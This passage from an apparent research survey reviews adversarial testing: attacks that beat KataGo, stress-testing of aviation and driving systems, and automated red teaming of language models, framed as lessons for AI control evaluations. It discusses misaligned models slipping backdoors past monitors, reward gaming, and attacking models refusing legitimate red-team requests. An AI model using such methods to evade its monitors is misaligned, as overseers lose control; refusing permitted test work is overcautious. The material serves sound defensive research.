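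Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under the rules it was "both trained and configured to use". KataGo was trained on several sets of rules, and its network receives the current rules as input. The rules in these games were at least as common in training as any other set. KataGo has options that make it pass more like a human, but they were turned off.

Timbers and colleagues had seen almost the same thing in their own Go experiments. Their attacker learned to beat the AlphaZero copy however much search the copy used, although the exploit took longer to find when the copy searched more. In the games they examined, the attacker did not pass until the board was nearly full. Both sides then passed, and the attacker won the count, though human players would have awarded the game to AlphaZero. AlphaZero's network had rated the final position as a certain win for itself. Timbers and colleagues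 guess that the network had seen such boards only at the very start of training and had since forgotten how they turned out.

I don't think the rulebook settles the dispute, because the two sides are answering different questions. The wins are evidence that KataGo's network misjudged the end of the game under rules it knew, but poor evidence that anyone could beat it at Go as people play it. A tester who wanted to know whether anyone could would have to treat all of the wins as scoring error. Control evaluations are usually meant to answer this second kind of question, because the developer isn't worried about a backdoor that passes the scorer's check but could never work in the real system.

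A stricter scorer is one way to avoid the dispute. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents game their rewards, includes a task in which the agent must beat KataGo from a favourable position. Only a resignation by KataGo counts as a win, so ending the game with two passes earns nothing. But the scorer also rejects some real wins, because an agent gets at most eight moves per game and scores zero if KataGo hasn't resigned by then, even if the agent is clearly ahead.

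Wang and colleagues did something more informative, which was to close off the disputed route and train again.

### After the patch

The patch, a few lines of ordinary code, stopped KataGo from passing while it still had a legal move outside its own secure territory. The passing attacker then lost all 1,000 games. The change hardly affected normal play. The patched network won 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits.

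At that point the measured attack success rate was zero over 1,000 games, but KataGo was not fixed. Wang and colleagues trained a new attacker from scratch against the patched version. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 games (95.7%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The attacker did equally well against KataGo without the patch, so it was not exploiting a side effect of the patch.

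In the new attack, the attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often failed to detect the danger until one move before the capture. The attack did not rely on passing or counting, and its wins are undisputed because captured stones come off the board under any rules.

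KataGo lost less often with more search, but it still lost most games. It lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits per move and 72% of 50 games with ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The 95% interval for the 72% figure is wide, from about 58% to 84%, but even 58% is a surprisingly high loss rate for a program far stronger than any human.

Training the attack took 2,223 GPU-days, much more than the passing attack needed. Wang and colleagues estimate that this was around 14% of the compute used to train KataGo itself. They also tried several simple attacks that people had programmed by hand. One of these, playing white, beat the unpatched network almost half the time, but none worked well against the patched one. That comparison favours learning, although nobody put comparable effort into the hand-written attacks. KataGo's users may be a better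 benchmark. Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing with the program since 2019 and, so far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited either weakness. However, those people were trying to improve their Go, and a red team told to break the program might have done better.

### Retrained defenders and retrained attackers

In response, KataGo's developers began in December 2022 to start 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where the ring attack was already under way, so that it would learn to handle them. By May 2023 this appeared to have worked. The old attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits, and even without search KataGo won 1,882 of 2,000, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' online collection of games.

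Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, this time against networks that had received the defensive training. The attacker won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network with 4,096 visits, using a slightly different version of the ring attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked two later official KataGo networks and built their own defence. They trained the original network against the latest attacker, trained a new attacker against the result, and repeated this for nine rounds. The table gives the outcome for the strongest ring attack on each network. Its compute figures use a later estimate of KataGo's training compute, which puts the original attack at 10% of that compute instead of 14%.

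| Target | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the target's | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | Attacker's win rate when the target searched more |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 network, no defensive training | 10% | 97% | 72% (10 million visits) |
| May 2023 network, 5 months of defensive training | 13% | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 visits) |
| December 2023 network, 1 year | 13% | 65% | 27% (65,536 visits) |
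| May 2024 network, 1.4 years | 9% | 75% | 56% (65,536 visits) |
| Network after nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 59% | 42% (65,536 visits) |

The win rates in the three middle rows rise as KataGo receives more defensive training. The attackers also changed, so the rise doesn't establish that the training weakened KataGo. Tseng and colleagues used a new curriculum schedule and had another year to work on the problem. The 47% against the May 2023 network may well have been partly due to search error.

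Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds include a clearer example of this. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did badly against the defenders they had trained on, and a developer who stopped after any of those rounds would have reported that the defender had improved. But the ninth attacker beat every defender, including those three. They conclude that the defenders from those rounds were no more robust than the last one, and that the attackers' training had got stuck.

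Each defender learned to beat the attacker it trained against and could still beat all the earlier ones. Over the whole process, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them. The defence training also weakened ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original network won 66% of its games against the one that had been through nine rounds.

Defensive training did not limit attackers to variations on the ring attack. Against the December 2023 network, one attacker learned to make KataGo give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating the board stopped KataGo from taking its compensation. The attacker won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits and took 6% as much compute to train as KataGo, but it did less well when KataGo searched more. Tseng and colleagues had started this attacker from an early stage of the original training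 run, before it had learned the ring attack. Attackers that started from the finished ring attack found more ring attacks. Varying the starting point of training therefore seems worthwhile for testers who want coverage as well as a high success rate.

Since almost any of these defenders eventually lost to somebody, Tseng and colleagues propose measuring the cost of beating them. They fix the compute that the target π uses per move, and define its training-compute robustness at level p as

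R(π, p) = the least compute that trains an attacker to beat π in at least a share 1 − p of games

where the attacker may use no more compute per move than the target. Each successful attack gives an upper limit on this quantity. For p = 50% there is always a limit available, because a copy of the target wins half its games against the original, and so R can't be more than the target's own training cost. Failed attacks give no lower limit, however, so the definition turns search error into a different number without removing it. It would still be useful to a developer deciding between two monitors, provided that equally determined people had attacked both.

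### What carries over to another target

Wang and colleagues also ran the ring attacker, with no further training, against two other strong Go programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The attack therefore seems to have depended on training against KataGo.

The weakness was much more widely shared than that, since human players have used the same idea to beat both of these programs and several others. Some people had blamed KataGo's trouble with large rings on its network design, which builds up from small neighbourhoods of the board. Tseng and colleagues found a similar gap when they built a Go program around a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of the board directly. The original attacker beat this program in only 2.5% of games at 512 visits, but after further training it won 78% at 65,536 visits.

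This complicates checking an attacker's dependence on practice by moving it to a second monitor. Even if the attack fails there, the two monitors may share the weakness, and the attacker may need only a modest adjustment to exploit it. To find out, testers would have to retrain the attacker on the second monitor for a while.

### KataGo since 2024

The newest network in these attacks dates from May 2024, so the win rates above describe past versions of the program. Later work mostly concerns network design. In the 2025 conference paper *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues mixed transformer layers with KataGo-style ones. They had the original attacker play 720 games from positions that already contained a ring. It beat a conventional network 70% of the time and the mixed network 24%.

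That is a large improvement, but only against one old attacker. KataGo's May 2023 network had shown a larger improvement shortly before a retrained attacker beat it. Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their network. They also trained both networks on a million human games to save compute, so neither is a substitute for KataGo at full strength.

KataGo has since moved to transformers. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but gives no results against trained attackers. The change might help with rings if Ju and colleagues are right about the cause, but Tseng and colleagues' experience with their own transformer is a reason not to count on it.

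Ordinary matches give little evidence of how well KataGo copes with an opponent built to exploit it. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). He had studied the program for months, and he won the deciding game with calm, territorial play. The result bears on how far KataGo is ahead of the best humans when both sides play normally.

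A month later, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, quoted the former world champion Ke Jie as saying that people could now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing like a fool, a method he traced to weak programs trained to beat strong ones. He said this on a livestream and gave no test results. A proper test would be to train a new attacker against one of the new transformer networks, with a budget similar to those of earlier successful attacks.

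## Simulators: learned adversaries in tests of aircraft, vehicles and agents

KataGo's attackers could play any legal move. Engineers who test aircraft and cars usually put tighter limits on a learned adversary, because an unrestricted one can nearly always cause a crash. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the test car's lane at the last moment. Nobody could avoid that collision, so it reveals little about the test car. The engineers want to know how likely a failure is, as well as whether it can happen.

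*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides safety validation into three tasks. In falsification, the adversary looks for any sequence of disturbances, such as gusts of wind or another driver's braking, that makes the system fail. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failing sequence that is most probable in normal operation, and failure-probability estimation adds up the probabilities of all failing sequences. The red team in a control evaluation does something close to falsification, except that it wants an attack that succeeds often.

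### The most likely near-collision

Lee and colleagues helped validate ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They tested prototypes earlier than the version that an aviation standards body accepted in September 2018 as the successor to TCAS, the existing system.

The adversary controlled how the simulated pilots turned and changed speed. It also controlled their climbs and descents until five seconds after the system's first instruction, when the pilots began to comply. Because the prototype was a compiled program with a hidden internal state, the adversary worked indirectly, by picking a random seed at each step. A seed is the number from which a simulator generates its random draws. The simulator turned the seed into a pilot's command, using a statistical model of US air traffic built from radar records. The adversary could therefore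 choose only commands that the model could produce.

A near mid-air collision meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The reward had three parts:

- at each step, log p(x | s), the logarithm of the probability of the pilot's command x in situation s
- at the end of a run with a near-collision, a constant R that is zero or more
- at the end of a run without one, −d, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest

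The last part lets the adversary learn even from failed runs, which the chess attacker apparently could not do. A miss of 600 feet brings a smaller penalty than a miss of two miles. R can be zero, because the adversary still avoids the penalty by causing a near-collision. Zero is the usual choice according to *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), which applied the method to software that predicts an aircraft's path.

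The logarithms make the adversary prefer plausible failures. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the total over a run measures how likely the whole sequence was. Suppose two sequences of ten commands both end in a near-collision. In the first, every command has a probability of 0.5, and the logarithms add up to −6.9. In the second, nine commands have a probability of 0.9 and the last, a sudden dive, has a probability of 0.0001, for a total of −10.2. The first sequence is about 25 times as likely and earns the higher reward. The constant and the distance penalty must be far enough apart that the adversary looks for a near-collision first and only then for a likelier one.

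Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which devotes more of its runs to sequences that have scored well so far. It found near-collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters with 2,000 runs per encounter, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters with 1,000 runs per encounter. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation found none in the same computing time. When the tree search found no near-collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether it had missed one or whether none was reachable from that starting point.

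The 18% is far higher than the probability of a near-collision. In about six million simulated encounters from the same traffic model, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision rate of roughly 1.7 in 10,000.

Many of the failures were still far-fetched. In some, a pilot flew hard against the instruction before obeying it. In others, an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards one that was about to pass. Lee and colleagues believe that such moves are even rarer than their model predicts, because the simulator left out the alerts about nearby traffic that ACAS X gives pilots before it issues instructions. A likelihood reward is only as realistic as the model used to calculate it. The search did find one problem worth fixing, though the developers already knew of it. Three aircraft all received the same instruction and closed in on each other without separating vertically.

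Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the adversary for making one fail but not the other. They kept the ten best sequences from each of 2,700 starting positions. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of these sequences, and with the roles reversed, TCAS alone failed in 39. In some cases ACAS X failed because it alerts later than TCAS, which is also how it avoids many unnecessary alerts.

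A later study, *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), used deep RL (RL with a neural network) instead of tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur, with less computation. Corso and colleagues explain that RL copes well with long runs and random events because it learns how to react to each situation instead of planning a whole sequence. But it may need a great many runs, and the training can be brittle.

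### Failures that happen once in 100,000 runs

Sometimes testers have no useful measure of a near miss. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied simulated agents that drove a car around a track or kept a humanoid body standing, where the only signal was whether the agent failed. A typical humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once, a tester would need over 300,000 random episodes, more than the agent had used in training.

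The adversary chose only the starting condition, which was the shape of the track or the position of the humanoid's joints. It relied on a neural network that predicted how likely the agent was to fail from each start. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide examples, so Uesato and colleagues trained the network on records from the agent's training, when it was weaker and failed more often. They then drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

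| Agent | Purpose of the test | Episodes, random testing | Episodes, learned predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Find one failure (median of five agents) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Humanoid | Find one failure (median of five agents) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Car | Estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | Estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three | 510,000 | 15,000 |

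The improvement was smaller when measured in hours. The search for a first failure was 27 times faster for the car and 61 times faster for the humanoid, including the time to train the predictor.

Uesato and colleagues also tried the simpler method of rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This often worked, but it never found a failure in one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle the old cases but was still vulnerable to others.

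Another experiment compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 still had a perfect record, so random testing could not distinguish between them. Using the learned predictor led to the choice of a version that was more than three times as reliable. A developer faces a similar problem when choosing between monitors that have all survived a weak red team.

The method assumes that weak and strong versions of an agent fail in related ways. This held for the car and the humanoid, but not for successive versions of KataGo.

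### Importance sampling

A steered test produces far more failures than normal operation would. To recover the natural failure rate, testers use importance sampling, which gives each run a weight:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the sequence in normal operation, and q(x) is its probability under the adversary. A sequence that the adversary makes 100,000 times as common as normal has a weight of 0.00001. The estimated natural failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs divided by the total number of runs.

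Suppose the adversary causes 1,000 failures in 10,000 runs, and each failed run has a weight of 0.00001. The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by the 10,000 runs gives a natural failure rate of one in a million. Random testing would need about a billion runs to see as many failures.

The estimate is correct on average as long as the adversary sometimes produces every kind of failure that can occur naturally, but it may still be wrong when the number of runs is limited. Suppose a second kind of failure occurs naturally four times in a million runs, and the adversary produces it only once in 10,000. Each of these failures then has a weight of 0.04, and a single one in a test of 10,000 runs raises the estimate from one in a million to five in a million, the true rate. But there is a 37% chance that none occurs in the test. The testers would then report one in a million, and the 1,000 failures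 they did see would make that figure look well supported.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Because their predictor had learned from weaker agents, it tended to overestimate danger, which made it less likely to miss a kind of failure. They also suggest running random tests alongside the steered ones and using the random tests' result if they find several failures.

### Training traffic to cause crashes

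In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied importance sampling to testing self-driving cars. They first trained an adversary to cause crashes on a three-lane highway. It controlled the eight cars nearest to the one under test. Every tenth of a second, each of these cars could change lanes to the left or right, or choose one of 31 levels of braking or acceleration. The reward was 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise.

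Ordinary RL made no progress because almost none of the training data was relevant to crashes. Feng and colleagues then discarded the time steps at which no crash was imminent, about 99.3% of the total, and trained on the rest, a method they call dense RL. With this method, the adversary learned to cause crashes, including one in which three cars together boxed in the test car.

To estimate the natural crash rate, they used a much more restricted adversary. All the cars drove as people do in recorded traffic, except that the network could change the probability that the single most dangerous car made a hostile move. The reward for a run x was

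r(x) = −(1 if there is a crash, otherwise 0) × w(x) × w₀(x)

where w is the weight under the adversary in training, and w₀ is the weight under a fixed policy that generates the training runs. A penalty for crashes looks backwards, but the network cannot avoid it by preventing crashes, because it doesn't generate the runs. It can only reduce w, by making the moves that led to the crash more probable. This is the change that makes the final estimate more precise. When the network did generate its own training runs, crashes became more common but the estimated natural rate came out too low.

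In the basic test, a 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, the test car crashed about 1.6 times in 10 million runs in natural traffic and 3.2 times in 1,000 runs in steered traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed to within the precision of the test, so the average crash in steered traffic had a weight of about 0.00005. Reaching a set level of precision took 91,000 runs in steered traffic and 190 million in natural traffic, about 2,100 times as many. This reduction in runs was much smaller than the 20,000-fold increase in the crash rate, so the weights must have been quite uneven.

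Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer fed it simulated traffic. They reached the same precision in 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. They calculated that natural traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each. Their traffic model covers other vehicles and road shape but not conditions such as weather.

More recent driving studies limit the adversary in other ways. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan, Paras and Bera, 2025) trains the surrounding cars, which normally follow fixed rules, to cause failures. *Dynasto* (2026) includes validity in the reward, using a model of safe following distance, so that its one hostile car isn't rewarded simply for absurd driving. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) penalises the adversary for how far its overall behaviour departs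 from normal traffic. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) gives the adversary a limited budget of disturbances, on the grounds that real dangers are sparse, though its purpose is to train safer cars rather than to measure their safety.

### What control evaluations can borrow

Several of these techniques should work for control evaluations, although none of the studies above applied them there. Testers could compare two versions of a monitor by rewarding attacks that get past the new version but not the old one. They could also reward the attacker using a measure like miss distance, so that it learns from failed attempts. The monitor's suspicion score is an obvious candidate, but a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that an attack is closer to succeeding, in the way that a shorter miss distance means that two aircraft are closer to colliding. An attacker can lower the score by doing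 nothing harmful, so the reward would also have to check for harm.

A disturbance budget corresponds to a limit on how many hostile actions the attacker may take in a session. Like the other limits on realism, it can reduce access error, and testers can state it in advance.

Importance sampling is harder to transfer to control evaluations because it needs p(x), the real-world probability of each behaviour. For traffic, engineers can estimate this by measuring how people drive. Nobody has comparable records of what misaligned models do, and there is no agreed way to assign the probabilities. The model's ordinary behaviour is a poor substitute. A well-behaved model might almost never write a backdoor, so the importance weights would make any successful attack count for almost nothing, and rewarding the attacker for likely actions would steer it away from the behaviour being tested. Pilots and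 drivers also do not normally look for weaknesses in a collision-avoidance system, whereas a misaligned model might choose an action because the safeguards handle it badly.

For this reason, the probability of harm can't be read from the attack success rate alone. It also depends on how often the model would attempt the attack, which the evaluation doesn't measure. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time, a model that attempts it in every session will cause harm in one session in 20, while a model that attempts it in one session in a million will cause harm in one session in 20 million.

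Some parts of a deployment have a measurable distribution, such as the tasks that users assign. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of database migrations and 1% of all other tasks, and one task in 1,000 is a migration. Testers can run many migrations to measure the 40% accurately, then weight the results by how often each kind of task occurs, which gives an overall rate of about 1%. That figure is right for a model that attacks on randomly chosen tasks, but a model that waits for a migration succeeds 40% of the time. A control evaluation has to allow for such waiting unless the model can't tell which task it has.

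When engineers don't have probabilities for the disturbances, Corso and colleagues suggest measuring how evenly the tests fill the space of possible disturbances, for example by finding the largest untested region. This requires a measure of distance between tests. Flight paths can be compared in feet and seconds, but there is no obvious unit for the distance between two ways of hiding a backdoor.

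## Language models as proposers of attacks: scale and coverage

Nobody has a complete list of what a misaligned coding assistant might try, so testers need a source of ideas. A language model can supply many without special training. Most of the measurements come from chatbot tests, where the attacker plays a user seeking a harmful reply rather than the AI system itself. The success rates below therefore don't carry over to control evaluations, though the problems of counting and coverage probably do.

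### From a prompt to a tested attack

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a three-step procedure that much later work has followed. A language model called the generator wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a smaller classifier trained to recognise offensive text labelled the answers. The generator and the chatbot were both Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, with a hand-written prompt setting up the chatbot for conversation.

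Perez and colleagues prompted Gopher with only the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and Gopher continued the list. They repeated this until they had 500,000 different questions, discarding any output without a question mark. The chatbot replied offensively to 18,444 of them (3.7%). The heading did not ask for anything hostile, so these failures came from the large number of questions.

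They then included five of the earlier questions as examples in each new prompt, picking each question with probability proportional to e^(10r), where r is the classifier's probability that the reply was offensive. A question with r = 0.9 was therefore about 55 times as likely to be picked as one with r = 0.5. With these examples, the same untrained generator drew offensive replies more often, and its questions stayed about as varied as before.

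Changing the heading directs the generator toward a particular goal. When the heading was about phone numbers, 3,206 of the chatbot's 100,000 replies contained one, and some of the numbers were real. When it was about home addresses, only one reply contained an address, which was apparently invented, and Perez and colleagues concluded that the chatbot was at low risk of giving out real addresses. By their own account of the method, a null result is evidence only about the kinds of question that the generator produced.

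Models can propose the goals of attacks as well as their wording. To find out which groups of people the chatbot insulted, Perez and colleagues gave the generator examples from a list of 31 groups and had it name 10,000 more. Some suggestions were useless, such as "gnomes" and "people who like brunch".

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) automated more of the planning. A tester describes a goal in ordinary language, and a large model writes specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for judging success. A program then combines the examples and disguises into instructions for a smaller attacking model. In the backdoor test, the examples might be particular kinds of backdoor and the disguises ordinary reasons for changing the code. Before any training, the smaller model succeeded 34% of the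 time on one set of goals and 21% on another, but the two sets used different scorers. On some goals it never succeeded, because the large model had changed the goal so much that it no longer matched what the scorer checked.

Testers therefore filter proposals before running them. A program can remove duplicates and badly formatted outputs, but checking that an attack obeys the rules and serves the goal usually takes a person or another model. Wallace describes two such filters in OpenAI's chatbot tests. One rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have, and the other rejects requests that already contain the harmful material and only ask for it in another form. A plausibility filter can remove the unfamiliar ideas that testers wanted from a model, so it makes sense to read a sample of what it rejects.

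### 674 attacks in three hours

In a case study in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, a paper from the security firm Dreadnode, one operator typed in the objectives and wrote no code. In about three hours, the AI agent ran 674 attacks across 68 goals, making 7,727 attempts in all.

The target was Llama Scout, a mid-size open model that Meta released in April 2025. It was easy to break; undisguised attacks succeeded 80% of the time by the agent's count. The study is therefore weak evidence about current frontier models.

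The headline attack success rate of 85% is 573 findings divided by 674 attacks. However, the same results list only 401 attacks (59.5%) as full successes and 20 as partial ones. The other 152 findings must then come from the 253 attacks that the target refused, and 152 is also the number of findings rated low severity. The 59.5% figure is closer to what most readers would call success, but it still depends on a judge that was the same model as the attacker.

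The case study used three strategies and five prompt transformations, one of which left the prompt unchanged. It therefore covered at most 15 of the more than 20,000 pairings in the agent's catalogue. The goals came from a prepared dataset, so the study does not test whether the agent can come up with goals.

Dreadnode did not compare the agent's choices with those of human experts. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, a co-author of the paper, told Help Net Security (*AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*) that skilled people are still better at long-horizon reasoning, at devising new chains of exploits, and at attacking systems with little history of attacks. The agent's weakness on such systems matters for control evaluations, which have a much shorter history than chatbot jailbreaks.

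### When the attacking model refuses

A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse a legitimate request to write a test. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that this had happened to Dreadnode's agent, and that well-aligned frontier models decline this work in sensitive areas such as self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. For that reason, Dreadnode chose a Moonshot AI model as attacker and judge.

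In preliminary experiments for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. The rate surely depends on how the requests are worded. Models newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, also refuse. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had to turn off step-by-step reasoning in their attacking model, GLM-4.7-Flash, because it refused with reasoning on.

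Refusals distort the attack success rate. Suppose testers make 1,000 requests, the attacking model refuses 850, and 60 of the 150 attacks it writes succeed. The rate is 6% if refusals count as failed attacks and 40% if testers leave them out. Neither figure measures how often attacks would succeed for goals where the model refused every request. Those are likely to be the most dangerous goals, because developers train models hardest to refuse them.

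*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) removes attacks that open with a stock refusal and reports incomplete or unscored evaluations as measurement failures. A control evaluation could do the same and report the number of refusals for each goal. This filter does not catch a model that agrees to help and then writes a weak attack.

Testers can also train the reluctance out of a model. *ADVERSA* did this with an open Llama model in about ten hours on one GPU. The trained model still strayed from its objective and sometimes refused during long conversations, which its training had not included.

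### What the instructions leave out

Padmakumar and colleagues object that most work on automated red teaming never lists the attacker's goals. Instead, the attacker tries to elicit any reply that a content-safety classifier flags as undesirable. An attacker could then learn to elicit only profanity, even if the classifier also recognises fraud, violence and much else, and the overall success rate would not reveal this. An average of 30% over ten goals could mean 30% on each, or 100% on three and 0% on the other seven. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore name their goals in advance and measure the success rate for each one. The same practice would suit control evaluations, because testing with a red team that only tried to plant backdoors shows little about data theft.

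Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found thirteen ways in which the instructions differ, such as length and the expertise expected of participants. They took five real sets of instructions for human red-teamers and had a model rewrite each for three kinds of harm (to people's autonomy, bodies and minds) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each version, a standard program refined them, and the researchers ran each attack against five targets. Of the 22,500 results, 20,812 were usable.

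| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The effect of specificity differed by type of harm, which the averages don't show. More detailed instructions succeeded less often for physical harm and harm to autonomy, but for psychological harm the most specific instructions succeeded most often, at 22.7%. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and narrower versions about 5%. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a grave harm explicitly triggered the target's refusals.

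These specificity results come from a controlled comparison. The results for examples and definitions are less certain, because some of the five originals had them and others did not, and the originals also differed in other ways. The study also used only one judge. The main patterns were the same in a second round with an unnamed frontier model as the attacker, though success rates were higher.

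Feffer and colleagues conclude that coverage is "a design decision" and that an exercise cannot certify the absence of harms left out of its instructions. This conclusion rests more on common sense than on their numbers, which measure how often attacks worked, not how many kinds the attacker found. They also report that changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target. Some of that 1.24 is presumably because targets resist some harms better than others, whatever the instructions. Still, it is sound advice that testers should publish the attacker's instructions with the success rate, or at least describe them if the text is too dangerous to release.

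### Volume, diversity and coverage

Volume is the number of successful attacks a generator finds within a fixed budget. Diversity is how much those attacks differ from one another, and coverage is the share of relevant kinds of attack they include. One of these can rise while another falls, although papers often treat a high value for one as evidence of another.

A common measure of diversity turns each attack into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and averages the distance over all pairs:

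diversity = average of [1 − cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)] over all pairs of attacks i and j

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* calculates this separately for each harmful behaviour, and finds that it falls as an attacker trains. If testers have sorted the attacks into categories, they can use the Gini–Simpson index instead, as *ASPIRE* (2026) does. With p_k as the share of successes in category k, the index is

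1 − Σ p_k²

which is the probability that two successes drawn at random belong to different categories.

*AutoPI* (2026) measures coverage as the fraction of techniques in a fixed taxonomy that succeeded at least once against a fixed target.

Suppose a taxonomy has ten families of attack. Generator A finds 1,000 successful attacks, 991 in one family and one in each of the other nine. Generator B finds 20, split evenly between two families. A covers all ten families, but its Gini–Simpson diversity index is only 0.02, while B's is 0.50. Someone who compared the generators on diversity alone would choose B, even though A found fifty times as many successful attacks and covered eight more families.

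In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), language models repeatedly tried to break into the same vulnerable system. Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%, but GPT-4o-mini used 98 different sequences of steps in 100 runs. The paper recommends GPT-4o-mini to testers who want coverage. That may be right, although the 98 sequences could still exploit the same few weaknesses.

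Coverage figures depend heavily on how finely a study categorizes attacks. The system in *AutoRedClaw* (2026) covered all nine of its risk categories and all twelve of its strategies within 500 successful attacks. For one of the two types of attack in the study, however, it had by then covered only a little over 65 of the 108 combinations of category and strategy, or about 60%.

A further difficulty is that *AutoPI* builds its attacks from the taxonomy it later uses to score them. To limit this circularity, it labels every attacker's successful attacks from their text alone, so each attack is credited with the techniques it contains rather than those it was meant to contain. Because coverage rises with volume, *AutoPI* compares attackers at equal numbers of successes. It also adds a vector-based measure of diversity that doesn't use the taxonomy. These checks make the comparison fairer, but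 they can't reveal a technique that is missing from the taxonomy.

### Exploring and repeating what works

A generator with a limited budget can look for new kinds of attack or produce more of a kind that already works. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between the two in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*.

They built on WildTeaming, an earlier method that uses 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 tactics for disguising them, collected from the internet. It picks a request and one or more tactics at random and prompts a language model to combine them into an attack. There are about 670 million pairs of one request and one tactic, and most of them fail.

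Zymet and colleagues replaced the random choice with a bandit, a simple form of RL named after slot machines. A gambler with many machines has to divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and machines that might turn out to be better. In Adaptive Instruction Composition each pair is a machine, and a small neural network estimates how well it pays. The attacking model itself does not learn anything. A round goes as follows:

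1. The program draws 500 pairs at random.
2. For each pair, the network estimates the expected success μ and the uncertainty σ of that estimate. The program then draws a score at random from a normal distribution with that mean and spread.
3. The attacking model writes an attack from the pair with the highest score. The target replies, and a judge model decides whether the attack succeeded.
4. The network adjusts its estimates to the result. If the attack succeeded, the program bars that exact pair from later rounds.

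The random draw in step 2 gives uncertain pairs a chance of winning. Suppose one pair has μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.05, while another has μ = 0.3 and σ = 0.2. The second pair will still draw the higher score about one time in six. The setting λ scales σ², so making λ 100 times smaller shrinks both values of σ by a factor of ten, and the second pair then almost never wins.

The table gives the results for 10,000 rounds against Llama-3-70B.

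| Method | Successes | Different requests among them | Different tactics among them | Average similarity of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (WildTeaming) | 876 | 864 | 876 | 0.262 |
| Bandit, λ = 1 (explores more) | 1,552 | 1,321 | 1,414 | 0.265 |
| Bandit, λ = 0.01 (repeats more) | 4,500 | 1,052 | 2,933 | 0.352 |

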